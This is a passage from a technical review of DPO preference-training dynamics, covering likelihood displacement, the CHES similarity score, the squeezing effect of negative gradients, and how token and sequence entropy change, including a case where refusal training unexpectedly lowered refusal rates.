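| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | below +0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 |

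These falls are large, but most do not meet the paper's definition of displacement, which compares the model before and after training. In four of the six settings, the chosen token ended above its starting probability. The 0.99 for Llama-3-8B was likewise a peak that "Yes" reached during training. "Yes" had gained 0.53 on average by step 5, then lost nearly all its probability.

That probability went to other spellings of the same answer, so the model still agreed with the statement. By step 100, the lower-case "yes" with a leading space, which is a separate token, had gained 0.69, and "yes" without the space had gained 0.26.

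The outcome was worse when the two tokens had similar meanings, at least early in training. In OLMo-1B, five steps of training to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.40 on average. But by step 25, "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and by step 100, none of the tokens that gained the most probability had the opposite meaning, for any model in the table. The early steps may still be more relevant, because ordinary training makes only a few passes over each pair.

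The chosen token also lost probability during DPO in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning, sometimes more than in the fine-tuned models. In Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning, the probability of "Sure" rose, fell to almost zero while "certain" with a leading space gained 0.93, and then recovered to 0.99 by step 100. The chosen token also lost probability under IPO, a loss with a finite target for the margin, although the falls were smaller in most settings.

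### Longer responses and the CHES score

When responses have many tokens, the hidden embeddings also matter. All positions share the same unembeddings, so an update at one position affects every other. The effect of one position on another is the inner product of their hidden embeddings multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the next-token distributions at both. When both factors are positive, lowering the probability of a token in the rejected response also lowers the probability of a token in the chosen one. Likewise, raising the probability of one token in the chosen response raises the probability of its other tokens.

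Adding up these effects over all pairs of positions gives a long expression with thousands of coefficients. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average and simplified the expression by setting them all to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}(y_c, y_r) = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2, \qquad H_c = \sum_{k} h_{c,k}, \quad H_r = \sum_{k} h_{r,k}$$

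Here h_{c,k} is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the k-th token of the chosen response, and h_{r,k} is the same for the rejected response. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden embeddings, minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A higher score means that the responses are more similar by this measure, so the theory predicts more displacement. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as parameters that training can move freely and describes only the change at a single moment, so its usefulness depends on how well the score predicts displacement in actual training runs.

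Razin and colleagues tested the score on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm with the same three models. They ranked the pairs by score, selected 512 around each of five percentiles, and trained on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the ranking matched the results exactly. Chosen responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Pal and colleagues had proposed another measure of similarity, edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other. It did not predict displacement, and neither did a third measure, the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings.

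The result also helps interpret the Mistral-7B run in which chosen responses gained probability. Tajwar and colleagues thought this happened because UltraFeedback pairs responses that differ clearly in meaning. But the same dataset can raise or lower the probability of chosen responses, depending on which pairs a model trains on.

Length may account for some of the score's success. Nearly all hidden embeddings in these models have positive inner products with one another, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score and a longer chosen response to lower it. The rejected response was often longer in the highest-scoring pairs, and the chosen response was longer in the lowest-scoring pairs. In one low-scoring pair, the chosen response was a 508-token recipe and the rejected one had 16 tokens. To filter data, Razin and colleagues used a second version of the score, which removes this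 bias by replacing each sum with an average over the response's tokens.

### A model that refused less after training to refuse

The most serious example of displacement comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more often. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses from the model itself. A second model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were of the same kind. After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

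Sampling both responses from the model does not prevent displacement, which occurred here even though the pairs were on-policy at the first update. The sampling may even have contributed, because the models usually refused at first and both responses were therefore refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. For those prompts, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over another that was almost the same, much like preferring "No" to "Never". The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 48 nats in Llama and 59 in Gemma, and the models began to comply. Training only on pairs of non-refusals also lowered refusal rates, so pairs of refusals were not the only cause.

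The size of the drop may partly reflect the learning rate. For each model, the researchers chose the largest rate that kept training stable, which was fifty times the rate they had used to test the CHES score.

They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, about 18 of roughly 370. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal. Training on them made both models refuse more often. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs had a similar effect, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again.

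The average log-probability of the chosen responses still fell after filtering, by 28 nats in Llama and 46 in Gemma. Adding a likelihood term raised it by 29 and 20 nats respectively, but improved refusal rates less than filtering did. The probability of the chosen responses was therefore a poor guide to whether the models refused. A refusal can take many forms, so the model's behaviour does not get worse if probability moves from one refusal to another.

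A further comparison used refusals and non-refusals written by a varied set of other models and labelled by people. The chosen responses gained probability, and refusal rates did not drop. Each pair contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, so the improvement could come from that contrast, from the different source of the responses, or from the lower learning rate used for this dataset.

### Benign and catastrophic displacement

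Razin et al. call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, as when "yes" replaces "Yes", and catastrophic if they are substantially worse, as when a model shifts from refusing unsafe requests to answering them. They suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well. In mathematics, few responses are correct, so nearly all the probability a correct solution loses goes to wrong ones. This fits earlier reports, including those by Pal et al., Yuan et al. and Pang et al., that DPO tends to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

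The labels "benign" and "catastrophic" describe the quality of the responses that gain probability, not how many there are or how evenly it is spread among them. In the four-response example, entropy rose in one outcome and fell in the other. Either outcome is benign if A and B are as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are harmful.

Even benign displacement can change entropy a lot. When Llama-3-8B gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99, its token entropy was close to zero. If the probability is instead split across three spellings of "yes", with 69% on one, 26% on another and 5% on the third, the answer is the same but the entropy is about 0.76 nats.

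## How pushing down an unlikely response concentrates the distribution

The embedding account attributes displacement to similarities between the chosen and rejected responses. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) focus instead on the negative gradient. They find that when training lowers the probability of an already unlikely output, most other outputs lose probability too, and the most likely output gains what the rest lose. This "squeezing effect" concerns the shape of the whole distribution, so it is more closely tied to entropy than displacement is.

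### One update in three factors

Ren and Sutherland begin with a general question: if a model takes one gradient step on a training example u, how do its predictions change on some other example o? For a small learning rate η, the answer is a product of three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \;\approx\; -\eta\; A(o)\; K(o,u)\; G(u)$$

The residual G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. In SFT, G equals the predicted distribution minus the target distribution, which is 1 on the correct token and 0 elsewhere. G therefore shrinks as the model learns the example.

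K measures how similar the two examples are under the model by multiplying the gradients of their logits, so it is large when the same parameters control both predictions. Ren and Sutherland illustrate it with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike.

A depends only on the current prediction for o. It converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. This keeps the probabilities summing to one.

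For a language model, each position in a response counts as an example whose input is the prompt and the preceding tokens, and the effects of all positions add up. DPO has one residual for the chosen response and one for the rejected response, with opposite signs. It multiplies both by the weight that starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows.

To extend this from one step to a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative sizes of K for different examples stay fairly stable. They checked this assumption directly on the digit classifier. For language models, K took too much compute to calculate, so they tracked a lower bound on it.

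### Where the probability goes

Consider the next-token distribution in a single context, and an update that lowers the log-probability of one rejected token r. In terms of the logits z, that log-probability is

$$\log \pi_r = z_r - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

An update can lower it by reducing the token's own logit or by raising other logits, which enlarges the sum. Gradient descent does both. The logarithm of the sum responds to each logit in proportion to that token's probability, so a step of size η gives

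$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1-\pi_r), \qquad \Delta z_k = +\eta\,\pi_k \quad \text{for every other token } k$$

The logit of the most likely other token therefore increases the most. Ren (2025) explains in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that raising the largest logit is the most efficient way to increase the sum.

The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 on a distribution over four tokens. Each row after the first shows the result of pushing down a different token, starting from the same distribution.

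| Token pushed down | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.890 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.899 | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.939 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.29 |
| A | 0.743 | 0.198 | 0.047 | 0.011 | 0.74 |

Pushing down D lowers D's probability by only 0.008 but raises A's by 0.090. Nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C, which the update did not target. Pushing down A instead moves probability from A to all three other tokens, which raises entropy.

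The factor A from the decomposition shows which tokens gain. Subtracting the weighted average logit change gives, for a small step and any token k other than r,

$$\Delta \log \pi_k \;\approx\; \eta\left[\pi_k - \Big(\sum_j \pi_j^2 - \pi_r\Big)\right]$$

A token gains probability only if its current probability exceeds a threshold equal to the sum of all the squared probabilities minus the rejected token's probability. In the example, the squares sum to 0.664. When D is the rejected token, the threshold is 0.654, which only A exceeds. When A is the rejected token, the threshold is −0.136, so every other token gains.

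Ren and Sutherland proved that, for a step of any size, the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. They also report, without proving it in general, that unlikely tokens tend to lose probability and that the squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated or the rejected token is very unlikely. The threshold explains all of these tendencies. The sum of squares approaches 1 as a distribution concentrates, and a small π_r subtracts little from it, so in both cases fewer tokens exceed the threshold.

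Entropy can fall even when the rejected token is relatively likely. In the table, entropy falls most when the update pushes down B, the second most likely token, because B accounts for much of the initial uncertainty. In this example, entropy rises only when the update pushes down the most likely token.

Even then, the remaining tokens become more concentrated relative to one another. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning, proves that a single negative update never raises the entropy among the tokens it does not push down, and leaves it unchanged if those tokens start out equally likely. In the last row of the table, the entropy among B, C and D falls from 0.69 to 0.65 nats, although the entropy of the whole distribution rises.

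### How large the effect can be

The proof covers logistic regression, where each input has a fixed feature vector and training changes only the weights that turn this vector into logits. K then reduces to the squared length of the feature vector, which only rescales the learning rate. A language model's features also change during training, and each update affects many contexts, so the two guarantees do not automatically carry over.

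Ren and Sutherland illustrated the result with 50 possible outputs and a learning rate of 0.5. When all outputs were about equally likely, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. In a second distribution, outputs 5 to 11 were fairly likely and output 11 was the most likely. Pushing down output 11 moved probability to outputs 6, 9 and 10. But pushing down output 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, moved probability to output 11 and sharply reduced the probability of every other output, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 outputs.

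Ren and Sutherland infer that squeezing should matter in language models even when the learning rate is small, because their vocabularies usually exceed 50,000 tokens. The formula offers little support for this because it does not include the number of tokens. For a given step size, the effect depends on how concentrated the distribution is and how likely the rejected token is. Ren and Sutherland themselves suggest that the clearer pattern with 1,000 outputs may have come from a larger effective step.

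An already very concentrated distribution also has little probability left to move. Suppose the four tokens start at 0.990, 0.005, 0.004 and 0.001, and the same step of size 1 pushes down the last token. The second token loses 62% of its probability, but the first gains less than 0.007. Entropy falls by 0.04 nats, compared with 0.23 when D was pushed down in the table. The log-probabilities of unlikely tokens can therefore drop steeply while the distribution barely changes.

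This may explain two seemingly contradictory results in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which repeated the 50-output experiments. It reports extreme squeezing when the rejected output is very unlikely, but also that the update "effectively freezes", with a maximum change of about 0.000003. Both can be true if one output already had nearly all the probability.

### Why DPO does not cancel it

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot occur where the chosen and rejected responses share a context, because the softmax terms cancel there. Ren and Sutherland accept this, but reply that the two responses stop sharing a context once they diverge.

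Ren gives the example of a chosen response that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". The second word of each follows the same context, "I", so the terms still cancel there. But "believe" follows "I don't", a context that doesn't occur in the chosen response. The update lowers the probability of "believe" in that context, and nothing offsets the increases in the other logits. The word that was already most likely after "I don't" gains the most. Through K, the change also spreads to similar contexts, possibly including those in the chosen response.

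This explains why squeezing can persist, but not why it should outweigh the effect of raising the chosen response's probability. For small steps, raising a token's log-probability has exactly the opposite effect to lowering it. If one step of size 1 raised D in the table instead of lowering it, entropy would rise from 0.64 to 0.95 nats. At the start of training, raising an unlikely chosen token could therefore spread the distribution as much as lowering an unlikely rejected token concentrates it.

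As training makes chosen tokens more likely and rejected tokens less likely, the upward push on chosen tokens weakens and the downward push on rejected tokens strengthens. This happens because the total change an update makes to the other logits is proportional to one minus the probability of the token it targets. That total is 0.05 times the step size for a chosen token with a probability of 0.95, and 0.99 times the step size for a rejected token with a probability of 0.01. DPO's weight shrinks both pushes by the same factor as the margin grows, so it does not correct the imbalance.

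Ren also argues from how updates accumulate: "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." A prompt usually has many acceptable continuations, so upward pushes from different examples raise different tokens and flatten the distribution. Downward pushes also target different tokens, but they all tend to raise the most likely token.

Ren tested this in a small experiment with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. He drew chosen and rejected sequences of equal length at random. Training on only the chosen sequences made the predictions flatter, while training on both made them more concentrated. But the experiment does not isolate squeezing, because widening a margin can concentrate a distribution even when the softmax terms cancel completely, as in the earlier four-response example with independent logits.

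Ren also uses accumulation to explain why chosen responses lose probability. Each chosen response gets a strong upward push from its own update and a weaker downward one from its rejected partner. The rejected responses to all the other prompts also squeeze it, and these small effects number in the thousands. Ren treats the upward pushes from the other prompts' chosen responses as negligible because a diverse dataset contains few similar examples. But the same lack of similarity would also weaken the squeezing. The explanation therefore works only if the downward pushes are stronger or more consistent in direction than the upward ones, which is more plausible late in training than at the start.

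*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) builds on this analysis by applying the decomposition to models that process both images and text. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already unlikely, and argues that DPO's weight often fails to suppress their gradient. One reason is that every pair starts with the same weight, however unlikely its rejected response.

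*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to residuals that grow quickly along directions where the loss is sharply curved, and proposes a training method that penalizes curvature. Squeezing and likelihood displacement can occur separately, although the paper treats them as the same thing. When D is the rejected token in the table, squeezing raises the probability of the chosen token if that token is A but lowers it if it is B.

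### Why it matters who wrote the rejected response

Ren and Sutherland use squeezing to explain why DPO often works better on responses sampled from the model itself. These responses consist mostly of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, so DPO more often pushes down the most likely token, as in the last row of the table. Responses from other sources contain more low-probability tokens.

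When rejected tokens are sampled at random from the model's own distribution, the effects cancel on average. Token k's logit rises by ηπ_k when another token is rejected, with probability 1−π_k, and falls by η(1−π_k) when k is rejected, with probability π_k, so its expected change is zero. In the four-token example, the model would sample A 80% of the time, and the resulting increases in entropy would roughly balance the larger but rarer decreases from sampling B, C or D. Real rejections depend on a judge's preferences, so this average does not predict how entropy will change during on-policy training.

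The strength of the push also depends on the form of the objective. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives an update that pushes down a penalized token's logit in proportion to π(1−π), where π is the token's probability. DPO's push is proportional to 1−π, because its loss contains log-probabilities. For a token with a probability of 0.01, DPO's push is a hundred times stronger at the same step size. Sampling from the model would offset this difference on average, because the token would appear only once in a hundred samples. But a fixed dataset can include the token even if the model would rarely produce it.

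### What happened in language models

To look for squeezing in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic-HH (a dialogue dataset also called HH-RLHF) and UltraFeedback. During training, they tracked the log-probabilities of responses to 500 of the training prompts, including the chosen and rejected responses, rewordings of both, answers to unrelated prompts, and sequences of shuffled words.

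In the main DPO experiment, all of these responses lost probability over eight epochs (passes through the data), at relative speeds that fitted the decomposition. The rejected response fell faster than its rewordings, while the chosen response fell more slowly than its own rewordings. Rewordings of the chosen response also fell more slowly than rewordings of the rejected one, although the model trained on neither set of rewordings. In several other models, the chosen response gained probability at first and lost it later.

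Ren and Sutherland also ran SFT for ten epochs and then switched to DPO at the same learning rate. Nearly all the tracked responses began to lose probability much faster, including shuffled words that resembled neither response in the pair. They take this as a sign of downward pressure on almost everything, which squeezing predicts. However, these sequences had almost no probability to begin with, so their decline is weak evidence about entropy.

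Longer SFT before DPO made the later decline faster. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to a more concentrated starting distribution, in which rejected responses are less likely. But longer SFT also makes the chosen responses more likely, so their probability has further to fall, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues had argued. The comparison does not separate these two explanations.

To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the prompt and the preceding tokens at each position in a chosen response, and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. The sum of these values over the response rose from −113 to −63 during eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose from −130 to −90 during SFT.

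This rise is the most direct evidence of squeezing in the paper. It shows that much of the probability lost by the tracked responses went to the most likely token at each position, rather than being spread across thousands of alternatives. If the responses averaged 100 tokens, the geometric mean of that token's probability would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53. Ren also found a similar rise after sequences of random words, so the change was not limited to text from the training pairs.

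Eight epochs is a long DPO run. In Ren and Sutherland's own comparisons, response quality was better after four epochs than after six. They also note that developers usually use a smaller learning rate for DPO than for SFT, which weakens squeezing. The experiments therefore show what can happen in small models after prolonged training, but not how much squeezing occurs in a short run on a larger model.

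### Why this is not sequence entropy

The most likely tokens in this measurement do not form a response that the model would write, because each is predicted from the preceding tokens of the chosen response. In ordinary greedy decoding, a model adds its most likely token to the text and then predicts the next one from the result. If the chosen response begins "I think" and the model's most likely second word is "don't", the measurement records the probability of "don't" but predicts the third word from "I think". Ren notes that the resulting sequence may not even be grammatical.

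The figures set a lower bound on token entropy over the same text. If the most likely token has probability m, every token has a negative log-probability of at least −log m, so the entropy at that position is at least −log m. Summed over the response, this bound is 113 nats before DPO and 63 nats after.

Entropy can rise even when a lower bound on it falls. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and after training one token has a probability of 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each. The top token's probability has increased, but entropy has risen from 1.05 to 1.84 nats. Such a rise is unlikely if squeezing is the cause, because squeezing takes probability from unlikely tokens instead of spreading it among them. Token entropy on the chosen responses probably fell in these experiments, but Ren and Sutherland did not report it.

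Ren and Sutherland did not measure sequence entropy or semantic diversity. Estimating sequence entropy would require sampling from the model, and after DPO these samples may be very different from the chosen responses.

They connect squeezing with the tendency of some models to repeat themselves, for example in a reply that thanks the user over and over. If DPO concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely, a model could more easily get stuck repeating common phrases. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately from other causes of repetition.

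### Supervised fine-tuning on both responses

If squeezing is strongest when the rejected response is unlikely, making that response more likely before DPO should weaken the squeezing. Ren and Sutherland tested this by adding the rejected responses to the SFT data, so that the model learned to produce both responses in each pair, and then running DPO as usual. The added SFT data makes the model worse at first, by design, because it trains the model on responses that people disliked.

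The measurement for the most likely token changed as expected. On Anthropic-HH, it dropped at the start of DPO because SFT had made the rejected responses likely and DPO was now pushing them down. It also ended lower than in the standard procedure, and the other tracked responses lost probability more slowly. On UltraFeedback, the measurement did not drop at first, but it rose more slowly.

To compare response quality, they trained Qwen1.5-1.8B on Anthropic-HH with two epochs of SFT, followed by two, four or six epochs of DPO. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku then judged responses to 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the model trained on both responses won against a model with standard SFT and the same amount of DPO.

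| DPO epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Both judges slightly preferred the standard model before DPO and the modified one afterwards, but they disagreed about the size of the improvement. With about 1,000 comparisons, sampling error alone is around 1.6 percentage points, so Claude's 51.5% after two epochs is not clearly different from a tie. Its preference after four epochs is much clearer.

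Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate responses from the comparison. Both models produced some, but the modified one produced fewer, so the win rates may understate its advantage. But adding the rejected responses doubled the number of SFT examples, and the experiment had no baseline trained on the same amount of other extra data. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra training rather than weaker squeezing.

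The method is also risky when rejected responses are harmful rather than just slightly worse than the chosen ones. Ren warns that DPO may not fully undo what the model learned from them during SFT. Ren suggests fine-tuning on a varied set of acceptable responses instead, so that the rejected response starts in a flatter part of the distribution without the model learning it directly.

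## Whether entropy falls or rises during DPO

Squeezing should concentrate a model's distribution, and the optimum of the DPO objective is also often concentrated when β is small. But some measurements show entropy rising, at least early in training, and in one theory the falling probability of chosen responses is a sign that the distribution is spreading out. These results conflict less than they seem to because researchers have mostly measured different quantities on different texts.

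### Entropy that rises and then falls

Shi and colleagues tracked entropy during offline training. They trained two of Cohere's instruction-tuned Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, for at most one epoch. The training data were 62,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs. They compared DPO with IPO and with a hinge loss, which stops pushing a pair apart once its margin reaches a set size. Their hinge loss also included a term that discouraged the chosen response from losing probability relative to the reference model.

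Under DPO and IPO, entropy over the ten most likely tokens rose at first and later fell, while the chosen responses lost probability. The shift from rising to falling entropy often coincided with the peak in win probability, an estimate of how often a reward model acting as judge would prefer the model's answer to one from another model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The reward model scored answers to 433 prompts. IPO gives the margin a finite target, so the reversal does not require a loss that keeps widening the margin indefinitely.

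Entropy can rise and then fall while the chosen token steadily loses probability. Suppose that at one position in a chosen response, the model gives the chosen token a probability of 0.70, an alternative 0.20 and a third token 0.10. Entropy is then 0.80 nats. If training moves probability from the chosen token to the alternative until each has 0.45, entropy rises to 0.95 nats. If the movement continues until the chosen token has 0.10 and the alternative 0.80, entropy falls to 0.64 nats. Shi and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They attribute the early rise to the chosen tokens losing their lead over plausible alternatives, and the later fall to the model favouring other tokens too strongly.

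The explanation applies to positions inside chosen responses. Shi and colleagues describe the entropy as a property of the model's outputs, but they do not specify in the main text whether they computed it on responses the model generated or on the validation responses. The curve is therefore good evidence that entropy need not move in one direction during DPO, but weaker evidence about how varied the model's generated responses are.

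Under the hinge loss, entropy over the top ten tokens kept rising, and those tokens together lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary. Both changes suggest a flatter distribution. Performance got worse here too, and Shi and colleagues warn that such a model may switch to the wrong language mid-answer. A peak in entropy therefore cannot be used as a general signal to stop training, although it may work for DPO and IPO.

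Shi and colleagues measured diversity across prompts by counting distinct word sequences in the answers to different prompts, with a correction for length. By this measure, models that gave chosen responses a lower probability tended to be more diverse, and under DPO and IPO diversity kept rising after entropy began to fall. This is possible because a model that gives one fixed answer to each prompt has no entropy, but can still use different words for different prompts. Shi and colleagues suspect that some of the late increase in diversity came from irrelevant or nonsensical tokens.

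### Preferences as information

Displacement is a consequence of smoothing, according to Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*. They start from the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the reference model's, and normalize it so that it sums to one over all responses:

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

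They call q the differential information distribution. It describes what the model must learn to get from π_ref to π. If an update makes safe responses more likely and changes nothing else about the model's preferences, q gives more weight to safe responses. A response whose probability doubles gets the same weight in q whether it started at one in ten or one in a billion.

At the optimum of the DPO objective, the ratio π\*/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/β), so q depends only on the rewards and β. Won and colleagues argue that general instruction-following involves many criteria, such as style, helpfulness and safety. Many responses satisfy them reasonably well, so q has high entropy, and learning it should flatten the model's distribution. Chosen responses usually lie near the peaks of the reference model's distribution, often because supervised fine-tuning trained on them, so flattening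 lowers their probability. On this view, displacement is part of learning the preferences. When preferences depend on factual correctness, few responses are correct, so q has low entropy and the model's distribution should become more concentrated.

The step from the entropy of q to the entropy of the model is the weakest part of the argument. Won and colleagues claim that smoothing corresponds to a q with more entropy than the reference model, and that concentration on the reference model's peaks corresponds to a q with less. Their argument is qualitative, and they acknowledge that a formal treatment is missing. The claim requires that the trained model stays reasonably close to the reference, and that responses the reference model practically rules out also have almost no probability under π or q. The second condition matters because, if training changed nothing, every ratio would be 1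 and q would be uniform over all possible strings, including nonsense.

The earlier example with four responses meets both conditions, but the claim fails there. The reference model's entropy is 1.09 nats. The table gives the entropy of the trained model and of q for the three outcomes, which all have the same DPO loss.

| Outcome | Chosen response | Entropy of the model | Entropy of q |
|---|---|---|---|
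| Even spread | 0.60 to 0.40 | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| Concentrated | 0.60 to 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| No displacement | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.28 |

In the last row, q has more entropy than the reference model, which should indicate smoothing, but the model concentrates on the response it already favoured. In the first row, q has slightly less entropy than the reference model, but the model becomes flatter. The claim may hold more often for a language model, which has a vast space of responses, than in this toy example with four. Still, the example shows that estimating q's entropy cannot replace measuring the model itself.

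### What the estimates measure

Won and colleagues tested the theory with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and on Magpie-Pro, another instruction-following dataset. To estimate the entropy of q directly from the preferences, they trained a separate model using the DPO loss without the reference model. In theory, this model converges to q. They then sampled four responses to each of 1,000 prompts and averaged the negative log-probabilities. For Magpie-Pro, they also reported a second estimate from the models trained with ordinary DPO. All figures in the table are in nats.

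| β | UltraFeedback, from preferences | Magpie-Pro, from preferences | Magpie-Pro, from the DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 696 | 882 | 426 |
| 0.1 | 620 | 694 | 236 |
| 0.05 | 611 | 731 | 376 |
| 0.02 | 464 | 710 | 334 |
| Reference model's own entropy | about 374 | 418 | |

In the two columns based on preferences, q has more entropy than the reference model at every β. The chosen responses lost probability during ordinary DPO on the same datasets, as the theory predicts. On UltraFeedback, the estimate shrinks as β gets smaller, which fits the formula.

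If DPO has converged, the last two columns should match, since both estimate the same q. Instead, the figures in the last column are about half as large as those in the column before it, or less, and three of the four are below the reference model's 418 nats. Those three runs would count as concentration by Won and colleagues' criterion, although the chosen responses lost probability in all of them.

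The second method has more steps at which errors can enter. Won and colleagues generated one greedy answer per prompt from the DPO model and one from the reference model, labelled the first as preferred, trained a third model on the pairs, and used its entropy as the estimate. They consider the estimate of 236 an outlier. The third model's log-probabilities were supposed to reproduce the log-ratio, but they increased with it for only 28% of prompts, whereas a random relationship would give about half. In another configuration, on a different dataset, the share was 80%. Without the outlier, two of the remaining three estimates are still below 418.

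Length is also a problem for both methods, because these figures are totals over whole responses, and a model trained without a reference to constrain it might well write longer ones. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) warn in *LLM Probability Concentration* that averaging negative log-probabilities over few samples tends to underestimate entropy, because it misses rare outputs. With 4,000 samples per estimate, that is probably a smaller concern here than length.

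Won and colleagues estimated the reference model's entropy, 374 and 418 nats, by sampling from it, but none of the figures is the entropy of a DPO-trained model. Sampling from the DPO model in the same way would directly test whether it had become smoother. They showed that chosen responses lost probability and that one estimate of q had high entropy. These results are consistent with smoothing but do not demonstrate it.

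### A variant designed to sharpen the model

Won and colleagues built a DPO variant called DPO-PG, for projected gradient, to compare smoothing with its opposite. Each update follows the gradient that raises the probability of the chosen responses, after removing any component that would also raise the probability of the rejected ones. Small enough steps therefore make chosen responses more likely without making rejected ones more likely, which lowers the DPO loss.

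With Mistral-7B, the estimated entropy of q was mostly lower for DPO-PG than for DPO. On Magpie-Pro, it was 264 nats for DPO-PG and 334 to 426 for DPO, excluding the outlier. On Magpie-G27, a dataset of responses from a stronger model, it was 324 nats for DPO-PG and 421 to 651 for DPO. Won and colleagues also compared the two methods on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. After training on Magpie-G27, the DPO models won 25% to 30% of comparisons and the DPO-PG model won 24%. After training on Magpie-Pro, the DPO-PG model scored 19.6%, within the DPO models' range of 18.5% to 23.4%. The gap was usually larger for Gemma-2-9B, with DPO ahead by 1 to 12 percentage points. However, DPO-PG had the better average rank on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

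Won and colleagues conclude that following general instructions requires high-entropy information and that answering factual questions requires low-entropy information. But their comparison cannot isolate the effect of entropy, because DPO-PG differs from DPO in other ways that could affect the benchmarks. It has no β and no reference model, and its updates on a pair do not weaken as the margin widens, so it resembles continued supervised fine-tuning more than DPO does. Shi and colleagues found a related pattern within DPO, IPO and hinge runs, where models that gave chosen responses a higher probability scored better on factual questions. This supports a link between factual recall and likelihood, which is a different quantity from entropy.

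### Measurements on the model's own outputs

A more direct test is to have a model write its own answers before and after DPO and measure the entropy at each token. Liu ran this test on Zephyr, a chat model made from Mistral-7B by supervised fine-tuning and then one epoch of DPO on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with β = 0.1. Both versions answered 200 TruthfulQA questions using greedy decoding, with a limit of 100 tokens per answer. Liu computed the entropy over the ten most likely tokens at each position, then averaged the results.

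| Stage | Token entropy (nats) | Answer clusters out of ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.175 | 9.28 |
| After SFT | 1.055 | 8.63 |
| After DPO | 0.776 | 8.01 |

In Liu's experiment, DPO lowered token entropy by 26% from its level after SFT, which took the effective number of options per token from about 2.9 to 2.2. Liu attributes a 34% fall to DPO, but that figure is measured from the base model and so includes the effect of SFT. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which Liu sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by similarity of wording. There the two stages had nearly equal effects, with SFT removing 0.65 clusters and DPO 0.62.

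This is the clearest available evidence that ordinary offline DPO can lower token entropy on text the model writes itself. However, Liu tested models compressed to 4 bits, on short factual questions. Averaging token entropy along greedy answers also does not estimate sequence entropy, because greedy answers are not samples. The result may not extend to other training recipes. In Tulu 3, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B, the number of clusters rose slightly, from 9.02 after SFT to 9.31 after DPO and a further stage of reinforcement learning. Liu did not measure the model between DPO and reinforcement learning, so either stage could have caused the rise.

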